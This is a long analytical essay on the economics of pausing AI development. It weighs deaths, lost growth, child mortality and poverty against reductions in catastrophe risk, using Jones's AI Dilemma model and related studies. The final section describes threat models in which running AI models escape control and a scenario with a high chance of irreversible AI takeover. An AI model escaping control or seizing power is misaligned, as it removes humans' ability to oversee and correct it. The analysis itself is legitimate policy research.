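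The remaining question was whether human extinction is bad beyond the deaths it involves. Nanda said that he values humanity's survival a fair amount, and that doing so is part of ordinary morality. Barnett doubted that it is part of ordinary morality. He imagined everyone alive choosing between 100 years of utopia, followed by a painless death and intelligent aliens inheriting the world, and two hellish years, followed by a painful death and replacement by new humans. He suspected that most people would choose the utopia, although it ends the species. They might, but that would show only that 98 extra years and a painless death can outweigh the survival of the species. It wouldn't show how much people would give up for that survival when they have less at stake themselves, as in a pause of a year or two.

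### *Guys I might be an e/acc*

A post on the forum LessWrong about effective accelerationism ("e/acc"), a movement in favour of developing technology as fast as possible, uses a similar calculation. Its inputs are 60 million deaths a year, a ten-year pause, and 40 years until artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as people.

If AGI would prevent every death, the 10-year pause would cause 10 × 60 million = 600 million deaths. To break even, it would have to lower catastrophe risk by 600 million ÷ 8.3 billion, or 7.2 percentage points. This figure is the same whether AGI is 40 years away or five. Over 40 years, about 2.4 billion people would die before AGI arrived, but they would die with or without the pause.

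The result also depends heavily on a fourth number, the amount by which a ten-year pause would reduce the risk. If the pause cut the risk from 20% to 10%, it would save 830 million lives in expectation and lose 600 million. If it cut the risk from 10% to 5%, it would save 415 million, too few to break even unless the avertable share were below 69%. Doubling or halving the yearly deaths would change the result less than raising the reduction in risk from Barnett's one percentage point to the ten that a more worried person might expect.

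The date of AGI affects the case for a delay indirectly, in both directions. Suppose AGI is 40 years away. If only people alive today count, about 5.9 billion of them would still be alive when a catastrophe could strike, and the risk reduction needed to break even rises to about ten percentage points. Researchers would also have had 40 years to work on safety already, so ten more might remove less of the risk. On the other hand, 40 years of medical progress at the pace since 1950 would cut death rates at each age by about 45%, leaving fewer deaths for AGI to prevent. Developers would also have decades to catch up after a pause, so AGI might arrive much less than ten years late.

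## Turning lost growth into lost welfare

The calculations so far count deaths and years of life. Advanced AI might also make people much richer, and a delay would keep them poorer for longer. Comparing that loss with a chance that everyone dies requires knowing how much better off the extra money would have made people.

The crudest method values a life at the income the person would receive. A 1% chance that everyone dies would then cost 1% of all future income, and any technology that permanently raised incomes by more than 1% would be worth the risk. Hardly anyone would take that bet, because people value being alive at far more than they spend in a year, and extra money matters less the more of it they have. Another $10,000 matters far more to someone who lives on $5,000 a year than to someone who lives on $500,000.

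### Utility and the value of a year of life

Economists handle both points with a utility function, which gives a number for how good a year of life is at each level of consumption (what a person spends on goods and services in a year). Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which the journal *American Economic Review: Insights* published in revised form as *The AI Dilemma* (2024), uses this one:

utility = ū + c^(1 − γ) ÷ (1 − γ), or ū + ln c if γ = 1

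Here *c* is consumption, with the present American average set to 1, and death has a utility of zero. The risk aversion coefficient, γ, controls how fast extra consumption loses value. Each doubling of consumption adds the same utility if γ is 1, and half as much as the previous doubling if γ is 2. The constant ū sets how good life is compared with death.

Jones derives ū from the value of a statistical life. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying, together they would pay $10 million to avoid one expected death. American estimates are around $10 million for a 40-year-old with perhaps 40 years left, or about $250,000 per year of life. Average consumption is around $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years' consumption. In the model, that ratio is utility divided by the product of consumption and marginal utility (the utility that one more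 unit of consumption adds). For the ratio to equal six today, ū must be 6 if γ = 1 and 7 if γ = 2.

| Consumption, compared with the US today | Utility if γ = 1 | Utility if γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 6 | 6 |
| Twice as much | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| Four times | 7.4 | 6.75 |
| 55 times | 10 | 6.98 |
| Infinite | infinite | 7 |

The difference between the last two columns explains most of the disagreement below. If γ is 2, utility has a ceiling, and seven years at today's American living standard are as good as six years of unlimited wealth. If γ is 1, utility has no ceiling, and enough money can make up for almost any risk of death.

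### Jones's rule

Suppose that AI makes consumption grow at some rate each year it runs, and that each year also brings some probability of extinction. Running it for one more year raises everyone's later consumption by the growth rate, which is worth growth × consumption × marginal utility in every later year. It also risks losing all the utility of those years, at an expected cost of yearly risk × utility. The size of the population and the discount rate multiply both sides equally, so they cancel. Dividing by consumption × marginal utility and by the yearly risk gives Jones's rule, which is to keep using AI as long as

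value of a year of life, in years of consumption < growth rate ÷ yearly risk

At 10% growth and a yearly risk of 1%, growth divided by risk is 10. The value of a year of life is 6 today, so people should start using AI. As they get richer, they have more to lose and less use for extra money, so the value of a year of life rises. They should stop using AI when that value reaches 10.

How long that takes depends on γ. With γ = 1, the value of a year of life is 6 + ln *c*, which reaches 10 when consumption is about 55 (e⁴) times its current level. At 10% growth that takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction over 40 years is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three. With γ = 2, the value is 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 when *c* is 11/7, or about 1.57.

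| γ | Years of using AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2%, growth divided by risk is only 5. A year of life is already worth 6, so people should never start using AI, whichever of these values γ takes. The break-even risk is 10% ÷ 6, or 1.7% a year. Jones calls the 1% and 2% "completely made up", and nobody can measure the real figure to within a percentage point. With γ = 1, raising the risk from 1% to 2% changes the best choice from 40 years of AI to none.

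### Using AI or never using it

The rule assumes that people can run AI for a while and then turn it off. In Jones's second model, which is closer to the launch described earlier, people face the catastrophe risk once, at launch, and keep the benefits if they survive. Jones asks how high the risk can be before never launching becomes the better choice.

Without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. Jones also discounts later welfare by 1% a year, after allowing for births. Together, deaths and discounting make each year count about 2% less than the year before, so one unit of utility a year for ever adds up to 1 ÷ 0.02, or 50 units. The sums for γ = 2, where utility is 7 − 1/*c*, are short enough to do by hand:

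- Without AI, the 7 adds up to 7 × 50 = 350. The 1/*c* shrinks by 2% a year as people get richer, on top of the 2% from deaths and discounting, so it adds up to 1 ÷ 0.04 = 25. Total welfare is 325.
- With AI and 10% growth, the second term is only 1 ÷ 0.12 = 8.3, and the total is 341.7. Launching is better if the chance of survival times 341.7 is more than 325, so the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 325 ÷ 341.7, or 4.9%.
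- With infinite consumption from the first day, the second term vanishes and the total is 350. The highest acceptable risk is 25 ÷ 350, or 7.1%.

The 7.1% can also be calculated as 1/7 × 1/2. The 1/7 is the gap between today's utility of 6 and the ceiling of 7, as a share of the ceiling. The 1/2 reflects ordinary growth, which would slowly close that gap anyway and so halves its total over time. Infinite wealth therefore justifies a risk of at most 1 in 14, and 10% growth would already provide most of that benefit.

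Medical advances raise the acceptable risk much more than faster growth does. If AI also halves the yearly death rate, from 1% to 0.5%, each future year counts only 1.5% less than the one before. Total welfare at 10% growth is then 7 ÷ 0.015 − 1 ÷ 0.115, or 458, and the acceptable risk is 29%. Halving the death rate without any extra growth would give 26%, so almost all of the increase comes from longer lives. Jones explains that mortality and extinction are "in the same units". In this model, the ceiling on utility doesn't limit the value of extra years of life. Less discounting would change the acceptable risks a great deal.

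The 29% doesn't depend on counting people who don't exist yet. Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so lower mortality also means a larger population, but the same calculation applies to the people alive today if one ignores births and discounts their later years at 1%.

### From never to a year later

Like Bostrom's 97%, these cutoffs compare launching now with never launching, so none of them is a break-even reduction. Jones mentions that delaying AI until it is safer might be best, but leaves this out of the model. The same equations can be used to find the break-even reduction for a one-year delay. It is the fall in risk at which a year of ordinary life followed by a launch gives the same total welfare as launching now.

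Suppose AI raises growth to 10% without changing mortality, and the starting risk is close to zero. A one-year delay leaves consumption about 8% lower at every later date, because it grows by 2% instead of 10% during that year.

With γ = 1, being 8% poorer lowers utility by 0.08 units a year, however rich people are. Over the equivalent of 50 years, that is 4 units. Total welfare with AI is 6 × 50 for the starting utility plus 0.10 × 50² for the growth, or 550. Cutting risk by one percentage point is worth 1% of that total, so the delay breaks even if it cuts risk by 4 ÷ 550, or 0.73 percentage points.

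With γ = 2, consuming 8% less initially lowers welfare by 0.08 units a year. As consumption grows by 10% a year, the same 8% loss lowers welfare by less and less, and the total loss is 0.08 ÷ 0.12, or 0.67 units. Total welfare is 341.7 units, so the break-even reduction in catastrophe risk is 0.67 ÷ 341.7, or about 0.2 percentage points.

If AI also halves mortality, an extra 0.5% of people die during the year of waiting. They lose their whole future, which reduces total welfare by 0.5%, or 0.5 points. The lost growth removes another 0.08 ÷ 0.115 = 0.70 units out of 458, or 0.15 points. The total is 0.65 points, and an exact calculation that tracks consumption and deaths through the year gives 0.66.

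The table gives the exact results, including some cases Jones doesn't report. The first cutoff is slightly higher than Jones's 35% because Jones uses γ = 1.01.

| What AI does | γ | Highest risk at which launching beats never launching | Break-even for a one-year delay, starting risk near zero | The same, starting risk 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 1 | 36% | 0.73 points | 0.55 points |
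| 10% growth | 1.5 | 10% | 0.31 points | 0.11 points |
| 10% growth | 2 | 4.9% | 0.20 points | none |
| 10% growth | 3 | 1.9% | 0.11 points | none |
| Infinite consumption | 2 | 7.1% | 0.29 points | 0.08 points |
| 10% growth and half the mortality | 2 | 29% | 0.66 points | 0.46 points |

The simple formula gives the 0.5 points for deaths if the mortality hazard is 1% and the avertable share is one half. Lost growth can be added to that formula as roughly 0.15 to 0.2 points per year of delay if γ is 2, and 0.6 to 0.7 if γ is 1. For the avertable share of 33% worked out earlier, deaths alone gave a break-even reduction of 0.25 points for a one-year delay. Including growth raises this to about 0.4 points if γ is 2 and about 0.9 if γ is 1.

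A higher starting risk makes waiting easier to justify. Each extra percentage point of starting risk lowers the break-even reduction by about 0.02 points, because a delay gives people a year of ordinary life before they face the danger. With a starting risk of 10%, γ = 2 and no medical benefits, a one-year delay is worthwhile even if the AI becomes no safer. Part of this advantage comes from Jones's discounting, which makes a later catastrophe count for less.

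Suppose the risk is 3%, γ is 2 and AI brings only growth. Launching now is better than never launching, because 3% is below the cutoff of 4.9%. But a year's delay breaks even if it reduces the risk by 0.14 percentage points, so waiting a year is better than launching now if a year of work removes a twentieth of the risk, or 0.15 points.

Including lost growth changes the results for the pauses that Barnett and Nanda argued over. Barnett assumed that a pause would halve a 2% risk, a reduction of one percentage point. With γ = 2, a ten-year pause would need a reduction of about 1.5 points to make up for the lost growth alone, so it fails even if AI saves nobody. A two-year pause would need only 0.3 points, so it passes. If AI also halves mortality, however, the two-year pause would need 1.2 points and fails. With γ = 1, it would need 1.4 points even without any medical benefit. Barnett's objection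 to a two-year pause can therefore rest on growth instead of a cure for ageing, but only if people keep gaining from extra wealth long after they are rich.

### Which γ to use

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, try values from 0.7 to 2, a range that they say comfortably covers the reasonable estimates. They prefer values above 1, which most of the estimates they cite support. For those values, they find that a planner acting for everyone would sacrifice a great deal to prevent extinction, and might give up AI altogether if the risk could not be reduced to zero. In their model, that conclusion reverses only if utility has no ceiling. Like Jones's cutoffs, their results compare a world with AI to one without it, so they are weaker evidence about a delay of a year or two.

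If γ is 1 or below, a planner would accept any chance of extinction short of certainty in return for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing, and it is hard to imagine anyone accepting a 99% chance of death on those terms. This is a good reason to use a γ above 1 when the possible gains are this large, which puts a ceiling on the welfare that consumption can provide. But economists estimate γ from choices between modest amounts of money, such as how much people save or what they pay for insurance. Those choices provide little evidence about how much people would value being a thousand times richer, and Growiec and Prettner warn that the same γ may not describe how people feel about extinction.

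A fixed ceiling also leaves out new products. No amount of money could have bought antibiotics in the year 1000, so the best life that money can buy has improved since then. For this reason, the economist Philip Trammell has suggested letting ū rise over time. If AI invented things that people would value as much as medicine, the gain could be much larger than one unit of utility in seven, even with γ = 2.

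The break-even reduction depends less on how fast AI makes the economy grow than on γ. With γ = 2, raising growth from 10% to 30% a year increases the break-even reduction for a one-year delay from 0.20 to 0.25 points, and even infinite consumption only brings it to 0.29. With γ = 1, the same change in growth raises it from 0.73 to 1.3 points. If γ is about 2, it therefore makes little difference whether AI doubles or triples the growth rate.

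Jones's figure of six years' consumption for a year of life is also specific to the United States. Someone who consumes a third as much as the average American gains more from each extra dollar. With γ = 2, a year of that person's life is worth only 1.3 years of their own consumption. The highest acceptable risk at 10% growth then rises from 4.9% to 15%, and the break-even reduction in risk for a one-year delay triples to about 0.6 percentage points. These figures assume that the poor get the same 10% growth as everyone else. If the gains went mainly to people who were already rich, lost growth would count for less than the American figures suggest.

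### Adding pauses to Jones's model

*'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs* (Tom Houlden, 2024) extends Jones's first model, in which people can switch AI on and off. It adds the assumptions that the economy keeps growing at 2% when AI is off and that a pause makes AI safer.

Ordinary growth alone makes a large difference. With γ just above 1, 10% growth from AI and a yearly risk of 1%, the planner would use AI for 15 years instead of 37 and accept a total risk of about 14% instead of 31%. In some cases the planner would no longer use AI at all. With γ = 2 and a discount rate of 5%, for example, the first year of AI would lower expected utility by 1.26 units through the risk of extinction and raise it by only 1.14 units through faster growth.

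Houlden then tests a six-month pause before an AI that brings 30% growth. The pause lowers the yearly risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%. In the results he reports, pausing helps only if γ is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause cuts risk by the larger amount. In the best case, the pause raises the value of the future by 3.27%, while the losses in other cases are around 0.4%. The margin between gain and loss is small, as solving the equations he describes for γ = 2, a 5% discount rate and the larger cut gives a gain of about 0.2%.

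In his last exercise, Houlden looks for the best length of pause if the yearly risk falls by 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. At 10%, a five-year pause would lower the yearly risk from 1% to 0.6%, and a 13-year pause would lower it to 0.27%. He originally concluded that no pause was worthwhile unless safety improved quickly and either γ or the discount rate was low. In August 2025 he added a correction, explaining that his code had stopped at choices that were better than similar ones but not the best available. With the new code, some pause is worthwhile in cases where he had previously found none to be.

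Because of this mistake, the 2024 table isn't good evidence against pausing, but correcting it doesn't produce a strong case for pausing either. With γ = 2, a 5% discount rate and safety improving by 10% a year, a pause of two or three years increases total welfare by less than 0.1% compared with no pause. Pauses of very different lengths produce almost the same welfare, so small changes in the assumptions can change the best length by years.

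A planner in this model can also turn AI off once people are rich enough. When γ is high, this keeps the total risk low, so a pause would remove little of it. If nobody could turn off a superintelligence after launch, the one-time model applies better.

### The growth AI has delivered so far

Growth of 10% a year would be five times the American average of the past 150 years. Jones chose the figure as a generous assumption about AI, and growth has not come close to it yet. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's main model of the American economy to estimate that the boom in building data centres had raised GDP by about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. Including the rise in share prices that came with the boom brings the estimate to about 0.6%.

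The effect is small for such a large boom because most of the money goes abroad. Spending on data centres and their equipment had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but about one percentage point of that paid for imports. When an American company buys foreign computer equipment, GDP counts the purchase as investment but subtracts it as an import.

Furman's estimates also measure the wrong thing for a break-even calculation. They count demand from building data centres and from shareholders spending their gains, while Jones's 10% would come from AI making people more productive or producing ideas itself. Furman thinks higher productivity is beginning to show, but calls the signs "debatable and not large" and leaves them out of the estimate. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper based mostly on work completed in June, Carollo, Crane and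 colleagues (2026) also find small effects on productivity growth so far. They think the recent improvement in American productivity probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI.

According to CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, output per hour, the headline measure of that improvement, grew by roughly 2.5% in the year to early 2026, but total factor productivity grew by only 0.07% after an adjustment for how hard people and machines were working. Total factor productivity measures how much output the economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Output per hour also rises when companies buy more equipment, as they did on a huge scale that year, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Even so, such low growth in total factor productivity makes a large effect from AI unlikely.

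If a year's delay only meant going without an extra 0.6% of consumption for that year, the break-even reduction would be about 0.002 points, or one four-hundredth of what the simple formula gives when every death is avertable. If AI permanently raised growth from 2% to 3%, the break-even reduction would be about 0.06 points with γ = 2 and 0.13 with γ = 1. Present growth is a poor guide to the effects of the much more capable systems that a delay would hold back. But anyone who includes 0.2 or 0.7 points for lost growth assumes an acceleration that has not yet begun to appear in the statistics.

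## Turning lost growth into deaths and poverty

Utility is an abstract measure of lost income. Slower growth also means more young children die in poor countries and people stay in extreme poverty longer. These losses are easier to compare with deaths from a catastrophe, but they overlap with lost welfare and with the deaths that medical advances from AI would prevent.

### Income and child deaths

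In 1975 the demographer Samuel Preston plotted life expectancy against income per person across countries. The Preston curve climbs steeply among poor countries and flattens among rich ones, and *Global Patterns of Income and Health* (Deaton, 2006) found much the same shape in data for 2000. The curve alone doesn't show that money saves lives, because healthy people may earn more, or good schools and government may make a country both healthy and rich. Life expectancy at every income level has also risen over time. Until about 1990, most African countries became much healthier even when their incomes were flat or falling, thanks partly to vaccines, clean water and the control of disease-carrying insects.

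Pritchett and Summers (1996), in *Wealthier is Healthier*, tried to isolate the effect of income. They compared changes over five-year periods from 1960 to 1985 within 58 developing countries, which removes the effect of anything that stays fixed in a country, such as its climate. After adjusting for schooling and the worldwide trend, they found that each 1% rise in income was associated with a 0.19% fall in infant mortality, an elasticity of about −0.2. Over 30 years the elasticity was about −0.4, perhaps because investments such as sewers take time to save lives. But the 30-year figure does not adjust for schooling, and in the data for 1960 to 1980 that adjustment shrinks the estimate from −0.32 to −0.20. Some of the difference between −0.2 and −0.4 may therefore be due to schooling.

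To test whether income was the cause, Pritchett and Summers used instrumental variables, which change a country's income but should affect children's health only through income. One was the price of a country's exports relative to its imports. Used one at a time, their four instruments gave elasticities from −0.23 to −0.98, all larger than the ordinary estimate, but only one was precise enough to rule out zero. Their own tests also rejected one instrument, the black-market price of foreign currency, which rises sharply during unrest that harms children directly. Deaton calls the instruments in this literature "more or less incredible", and Bazzi and Clemens, in *Blunt Instruments*, cite a similar judgment of growth research in general.

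Deaton's main objection is to measuring falls in infant mortality as percentages. Between 1970 and 2000, infant mortality fell by 71% in Sweden, from 11 to 3.2 deaths per thousand births, and by 45% in Mali, from 225 to 124. But Mali's rate fell by 101 deaths per thousand, and Sweden's by only 8. Across all countries, faster growth goes with larger percentage falls in infant mortality, but the link nearly vanishes when Deaton measures the falls in deaths per thousand births. Rich countries grew faster in those decades and also had larger percentage falls.

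This objection is weaker against Pritchett and Summers, who left out countries with incomes above $6,000. But in their own figures, infant mortality in Jamaica fell by 74% over 30 years while income grew by 39%, and in Brazil it fell by only 50% while income grew by 190%. In China, almost all the improvement came before the economic boom. Deaton's best guess is that education and the political will to improve health matter more than income over decades, though he adds that the lack of a correlation doesn't prove that income has no effect.

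Later research has estimated the average more precisely but hasn't settled the dispute, because pooling studies can't remove any bias they share. O'Hare, Makuta and colleagues (2013), in *Income and child mortality in developing countries*, pooled the results of 24 studies and got an elasticity of −0.28 for deaths before the age of five, with a 95% interval from −0.19 to −0.37.

Studies with better designs disagree widely. *Local Economic Growth and Infant Mortality* (Kammerlander and Schulze, 2021) compared children born to the same mother in the same place at different times, in 46 countries, using the brightness of lights at night to measure local economic activity. Ten years of average growth in brightness lowered the chance that a baby would die in its first year by 0.11 percentage points from an average of 6.6%, a relative fall of 1.7%. If the brighter lights reflect income growth of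 2% a year, the elasticity is only about −0.09. Lights are a rough measure of income, however, and the error probably pulls the estimate towards zero.

By contrast, Tolonen (2018), in *Local Industrial Shocks and Infant Mortality*, found that infant mortality fell by more than half around new large gold mines in Africa. Grogan and Moers (2016), in *Wealthier is not healthier for children in Sub-Saharan Africa*, used commodity prices to predict changes in national income and found that higher income did not make children healthier. A range of −0.2 to −0.4 is reasonable for a calculation, but the true effect could be close to zero.

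### Child deaths from a one-year delay

At the 10% growth assumed in the welfare calculation, a one-year delay leaves incomes about 8% lower at every later date (between 7% and 8%, depending on how growth is compounded). UN IGME's *Levels and trends in child mortality* (2026) gives 4.9 million deaths before the age of five in 2024. An 8% loss of income adds 1.6% to these deaths, or 78,000 a year, if the elasticity is −0.2, and 3.2%, or 157,000 a year, if it is −0.4.

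| Income shortfall in poor countries | Extra child deaths a year, elasticity −0.2 | Elasticity −0.28 | Elasticity −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 78,000 | 110,000 | 157,000 |
| 2% | 20,000 | 27,000 | 39,000 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 14,000 | 20,000 |

The bottom row shows the losses from a year's delay if AI added only one percentage point to growth. Pritchett and Summers calculated that 1% more income would have prevented 26,000 to 53,000 child deaths in 1990. The figure is lower now because far fewer children die.

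The shortfall and the elasticity are the weak inputs. The shortfall assumes a growth rate that no large economy is close to, and that poor countries share it fully. The elasticity comes mostly from comparing countries that grew at different speeds, which suits this case because a delay slows income growth rather than reducing income. Recessions may do more harm than slower growth. *Aggregate Income Shocks and Infant Mortality in the Developing World* (Baird, Friedman and Schady, 2011) examined 1.7 million births in 59 countries and found a large rise in infant deaths when income fell, especially among girls. *Aggregate Economic Shocks and Infant Mortality* (Schady and Smitz, 2012), which covered mainly middle-income countries, found a consistent effect only when GDP fell by 15% or more.

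The 78,000 to 157,000 deaths from lower incomes equal 0.1% to 0.3% of the 62 million deaths a year that a general cure might address. This comparison understates the income effect, because incomes stay 8% lower year after year, while a one-year delay loses only one year of the cure's benefits.

The total is the first year's extra deaths divided by the rate at which child deaths are falling. Pritchett and Summers found that infant mortality fell by about 1% a year even with no change in income. With an elasticity of −0.2, growth of 10% a year would lower it by another 2% a year, so the total is 78,000 ÷ 0.03, or 2.6 million. With −0.4, it is 157,000 ÷ 0.05, or 3.1 million. Doubling the elasticity adds only a fifth to the total because child deaths also fall faster. The calculation doesn't include changes in the number of births. About three million deaths is a twentieth of one year's deaths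 from all causes, and a delay would have to lower catastrophe risk by 0.03 to 0.04 percentage points to offset them.

Adults are harder to include. Infections kill a smaller proportion of adults than of children, and some dangers to adults, such as cars and tobacco, can increase as countries get richer. Pritchett and Summers estimated that 10% more income adds about a month to life expectancy, but they could not rule out zero. Also, statisticians had mostly estimated life expectancy in poor countries from child mortality, so those figures contain little information about adults.

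### How much lost income causes one death

American regulators have a different method, which covers adults too. A safety rule that costs money leaves people with less to spend on doctors, better food and safer cars, so a very expensive rule could cause more deaths than it prevents. In 1992 the White House budget office delayed a rule on air contaminants at work for this reason. Congress's auditors objected that although richer people live longer, nobody had established that income was the cause.

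Broughel and Viscusi (2017), in *Death by Regulation*, compare two ways to estimate how much lost income causes one death. Direct estimates use the observed relationship between income and mortality, adjusted for factors such as education and earlier health, and range from $8 million to $26 million per death. Broughel and Viscusi consider these figures too low, because illness also makes people poor, which makes the effect of income on health look larger than it is.

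Broughel and Viscusi prefer to start from the value of a statistical life and the share of extra income that people spend on health. Suppose people spend $10 million to prevent one death and put ten cents of each extra dollar into health. If they lose $100 million of income, they spend $10 million less on health, and one more person dies. Broughel and Viscusi's own inputs give one death for every $75 million to $123 million of lost income. The published update, *The Mortality Cost of Expenditures*, raises the range to $83–134 million in 2019, with a midpoint of $108.5 million.

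This method avoids confusing cause and effect in the mortality data, but it assumes rather than shows that people cut health spending when they get poorer, and that these cuts cause deaths at the rate implied by the value of a statistical life. Experiments and accidents of policy give mixed support for the idea that income improves health, with better evidence for children than for adults. Among the studies that Broughel and Viscusi review, one of Swedish lottery players found that winners were less likely to die, while a later one found no effect on adult mortality. Americans who received larger pensions because of a quirk in the law had higher death rates than those who received less. Cash payments to poor Mexican families did improve children's health.

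With average American consumption of $40,000, an 8% shortfall is $3,200 per person per year. At one death per $108.5 million of lost consumption, that would cause one extra death a year for every 34,000 people, or about 10,000 a year in the United States. The direct estimates would give 42,000 to 136,000 deaths a year.

Dollar figures for Americans don't apply to poorer countries, where a much smaller loss can cause a death. If the loss that causes one death is proportional to income, the same rate applies everywhere and the world has about 240,000 extra deaths a year, including adults. That is a guess, but it isn't far above the estimate for children alone. Fifty years at this rate would cause 12 million deaths, equivalent to about 0.15 percentage points of catastrophe risk. The real total should be lower, because people who get much richer can afford to protect their health even if they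 are 8% poorer than they might have been.

### Growth and extreme poverty

According to the World Bank's *Poverty* page, the number of people in extreme poverty fell from about 2.3 billion in 1990 to 811 million in 2026. The United Nations' *No poverty* page gives a figure of 826 million, about a tenth of humanity. Both use a poverty line of $3 a day, adjusted for price differences between countries.

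The best-known evidence that growth reduces poverty is *Growth Is Good for the Poor* (2002), by the economists David Dollar and Aart Kraay. It compared average incomes with those of the poorest fifth of the population in 92 countries over four decades. The two rose in proportion, so when average income grew 10%, the incomes of the poorest fifth typically grew about 10% too. This is an average, and in some countries and periods the poor gained much less. The study also doesn't show that growth alone caused these gains, since peace and competent government help both the economy and the poor. The head of the World Bank's poverty department, quoted in the Bank's *Poverty and Inequality Update* (2025), calls for broad-based growth "but also much more", including health care and education.

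If incomes everywhere were 8% lower, people who would have had between $3 and $3.26 a day would fall below the $3 poverty line. The World Bank estimates that 3.7 billion people live on less than $8.30 a day, so about 2.9 billion live on between $3 and $8.30. If their incomes were spread evenly over that range, about 140 million of them would have between $3 and $3.26.

After a one-year delay, growth at 10% a year would make up the missing 8% in about ten months (0.8 years), so each person whom AI would have lifted out of poverty would escape that much later. Even if AI would eventually have lifted out all 811 million, the delay would add about 650 million person-years of extreme poverty.

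To compare this with a catastrophe, we have to judge how bad poverty is. A catastrophe that takes 40 years from each of 8.3 billion people destroys 332 billion years of life, so each percentage point of risk is an expected loss of 3.3 billion years. If avoiding a year of extreme poverty is worth a fifth of a year of life, the delay breaks even on poverty alone if it cuts the risk by 0.04 percentage points. If it is worth a full year of life, which seems far too much, the delay has to cut the risk by 0.2 points.

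### How much growth would reach the poorest

Dollar and Kraay compared people within countries, so their result doesn't show that growth in California or Shenzhen helps people in Congo. AI's profits may go mostly to the owners of models, chips and data centres, and poor countries that depend on cheap labour could lose customers if AI does the same work for less. Pritchett and Summers mention the extreme case in which all of a country's growth goes to its richest 1% and nobody's health improves.

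Recent trends give little reason to expect growth to reduce poverty and deaths automatically. Mahler's *Extreme Poverty* (2026) reports that over half of the world's poor live in countries where poverty is increasing, often because of conflict and weak government. Mahler warns that another 600 million people could fall into extreme poverty by 2050 if present trends continue. Child mortality is still falling, but WHO's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows as 4.9 million children die* (2026) reports that the decline has slowed by more than 60% since 2015. A country at war may be unable to use new technology or attract investment, however fast the rest of the world grows.

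If only a quarter of the growth reached poor countries, a one-year delay would leave their incomes 2% lower instead of 8%, and the extra child deaths would fall to between 20,000 and 39,000 a year. If AI made some poor countries poorer, delay would save lives there. Similarly, growth would not shorten the time the 811 million people spend below the poverty line unless it reached them.

Late gains differ from small ones because a one-year delay in launch still delays them by a year, even if they reach a country ten years after launch. The same is true of medical advances that arrive slowly. The harm from the delay shrinks only by what ordinary progress achieves in the meantime.

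New medicine could reach the poorest people before higher incomes do, as vaccines did, but a new drug for pneumonia would face the same obstacles as existing antibiotics. AI might help more by letting nurses do work that now needs a doctor.

### Counting the same loss twice

Pritchett and Summers deliberately measured the total effect of income on mortality, including the effect of what richer families and governments spend on food, water and clinics. AI's medicine might save some of the same children as this spending. If medicine would prevent a third of child deaths anyway, slower growth can only affect the remaining two thirds, and the number of deaths it causes falls from about three million to two million.

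A second overlap occurs when someone counts lost income as lost welfare and then adds the deaths it causes. Money is valuable partly because it buys safety, so this counts some of the loss twice. In the American example, people lose $3,200 each, of which they would have spent about $320 on health. Valuing the resulting deaths at $10 million each also gives roughly $320 per person, so adding them to the lost income overstates the loss by about a tenth. With a direct estimate of one death per $8 million of lost income, the deaths are valued at $4,000 per person, and adding them more than doubles the calculated loss.

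There are two consistent ways to calculate the losses from a one-year delay. One counts only deaths, and the other counts deaths that medicine would have prevented plus the welfare lost from slower growth. The table assumes an avertable share of 33%, γ = 2 and 10% growth with AI.

| Loss | Deaths only | Deaths and welfare | Everything added together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths that AI's medicine would have prevented | 0.25 points | 0.25 points | 0.25 points |
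| Welfare lost from slower growth | not counted | 0.15 points | 0.15 points |
| Child deaths from lower incomes | 0.02 points | already in welfare | 0.035 points |
| Extra time in extreme poverty | not counted | already in welfare | 0.04 points |
| Break-even reduction | 0.27 points | 0.40 points | 0.48 points |

The second column of figures uses American incomes, which understates what growth is worth to the poor. The remedy is to repeat the welfare calculation at their incomes rather than add a separate line for poverty. A model of people's own consumption may also leave out what richer governments spend on other people's children. That could justify adding back some of the child deaths, though they come to less than 0.04 points.

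Using the value of a statistical life can also lead to double counting. That value already reflects everything people expect to enjoy if they survive, including what they will buy with their future earnings. Someone who values each death at $10 million and then adds the dead person's lost wages has therefore counted those wages twice.

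## Estimating how much risk a delay removes

On the assumptions used so far, the losses from a one-year delay are equivalent to between 0.3 and 0.9 percentage points of catastrophe risk. The delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by more than that, however high the risk is to begin with. If a year's work would halve a 4% risk, the delay would remove 2 percentage points, which is a good reason to wait. A 50% risk that would still be 50% a year later is not a reason to wait.

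### Danger from waiting and danger from advancing

The break-even formula assumes that all the catastrophe risk comes at launch, but some of it may come from models already in use. *State risk* builds up over time, because a capable model could escape control in any month that a company runs it. *Step risk* comes from each advance, when developers train a stronger model whose behaviour nobody yet knows. Bostrom introduced the distinction in his book *Superintelligence*, as Damon Binder notes in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021).

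A pause in development stops step risk while it lasts, but state risk continues because the existing models are still running. If those models carry a state risk of 0.1% a month, a 12-month pause adds about 1.2 percentage points of risk. The next advance still has to be made afterwards. If its step risk is 2%, the pause makes people safer only when the year's safety work cuts that to below 0.8%. If the advances still to come carry a total risk of 20%, the work only has to cut that to below 18.8%. Pausing therefore helps most when present models carry little risk and later ones carry much more.

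Slower development has a similar drawback. The company makes the same advances, so step risk stays the same unless safety improves, but it spends longer at each level of capability, which increases state risk.

### Gan's scenario

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* combines both kinds of risk in one model. Its numbers come from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026. In that example, full-speed development takes 18 months to go from automated software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts, and it carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. If outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it, the chance would fall to about 40%. In both works, the catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control, which would not necessarily kill everyone.

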